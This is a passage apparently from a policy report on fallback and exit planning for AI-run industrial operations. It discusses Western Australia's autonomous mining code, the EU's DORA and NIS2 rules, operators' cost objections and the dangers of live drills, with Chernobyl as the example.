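The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) contains some of the most specific rules for driverless mines. The code of practice covers driverless trucks, loaders, drills and bulldozers. Courts may use it to judge what a mine operator could reasonably have done, but an operator can choose another method if it protects people at least as well.

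The code says an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as one with drivers, even when it loses communications, and its machines should fail to a safe state. Mines should keep records of changes to the control system and manage any switch between autonomous and manned operation. They should also have procedures for isolating the autonomous area and shutting down its machines, and regularly test their emergency plans on paper and in drills with everyone on site.

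These measures would help a mine stop its trucks safely, but they don't require the mine to keep moving ore without the system. That is reasonable for a regulator whose job is to prevent injuries. The code also excludes remote operations centres, such as those in Perth from which several iron-ore companies supervise distant mines, although one failure at such a centre could interrupt several mines.

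Western Australia has since replaced the law under which it issued the code. A government listing, ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, places the code under the 2020 safety act and its regulations. The state's *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022* contain separate provisions on "externally-controlled plant", which seems to include driverless trucks, and on testing emergency plans. Other states can set different rules. According to Burns's *NSW Mine Safety Legislation* (2022), a presentation by the chief inspector in New South Wales, workplace safety is a state responsibility in Australia, and the national government cannot override the states.

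### What banks already have to do

Banks in the EU face much stricter rules on leaving a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to have an exit strategy for any outside computer service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting their business or harming the service to their customers. They must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and test the plan sufficiently. Contracts for these services must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

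DORA also requires each financial company to keep a register of its contracts with suppliers of computer services. European supervisors use these registers to find suppliers on which much of the financial system depends. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, which are now under direct European oversight. Industrial regulators could use a similar register to find cases like the six chemical plants that share one model.

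The EU law for industry closest to DORA is the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which covers many chemical producers and some manufacturers. It requires them to plan for business continuity and manage supplier risks, but it has no exit duty as detailed as DORA's.

Industrial companies could probably keep a register easily, since those that follow the CISA guidance will already have most of the information. A full exit duty would be harder to meet, because a bank mainly has to move software and data, while a mine may need drivers, cabs and wider roads. A bank's exit plan also tends to assume that the old supplier keeps working during the move, so it offers less protection when a company has to switch off an AI immediately. DORA is too new to show whether the exit plans it requires work in a crisis.

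A sensible compromise would be to require exit tests only where customers would run short before they could get a substitute. That rule would cover the plant in the example but not a perfume factory. Regulators could also let plants pass in different ways. One plant might keep skilled operators, while another might hold enough stock to last until it had a second model running.

### What operators object to

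Companies that run old equipment may find much of this advice unrealistic. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that similar cybersecurity recommendations are good but should have come 15 or 20 years ago. Some plants can't easily replace old systems, or even separate them from the rest of the network, without interrupting essential services. The same problem affects a plant that removed its manual controls years ago. Requiring manual controls only in new installations and major rebuilds would cost far less than making every existing plant restore them.

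Cost is also a fair objection, particularly where competitors don't have to pay for a fallback. Suppose AI saves a plant $10 a tonne and a fallback costs $3 a tonne. The plant still saves $7, but a foreign rival with the same AI and no fallback can charge $3 less. A rule that covers every domestic producer removes this disadvantage among them, but not against imports. Where a fallback mainly benefits the public, as with a chemical for drinking water, governments could pay part of the cost or include it in supply contracts.

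Drills can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The grid controller had delayed the test for hours, so a night shift with little preparation had to run it. Operators had disabled several protections and went ahead at far below the planned power, and flaws in the reactor's design then led to catastrophe.

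Practising withdrawal on a real plant can be dangerous, which is a good reason to hold surprise drills only on a simulator. In drills on the real plant, the crew should know the plan in advance, keep every protection switched on and stop if conditions differ from those they prepared for. Some processes are too dangerous to hand over to the crew for practice. Their owners would have to rely on simulators and a tested automatic fallback, and accept that they know less about how a real withdrawal would go.
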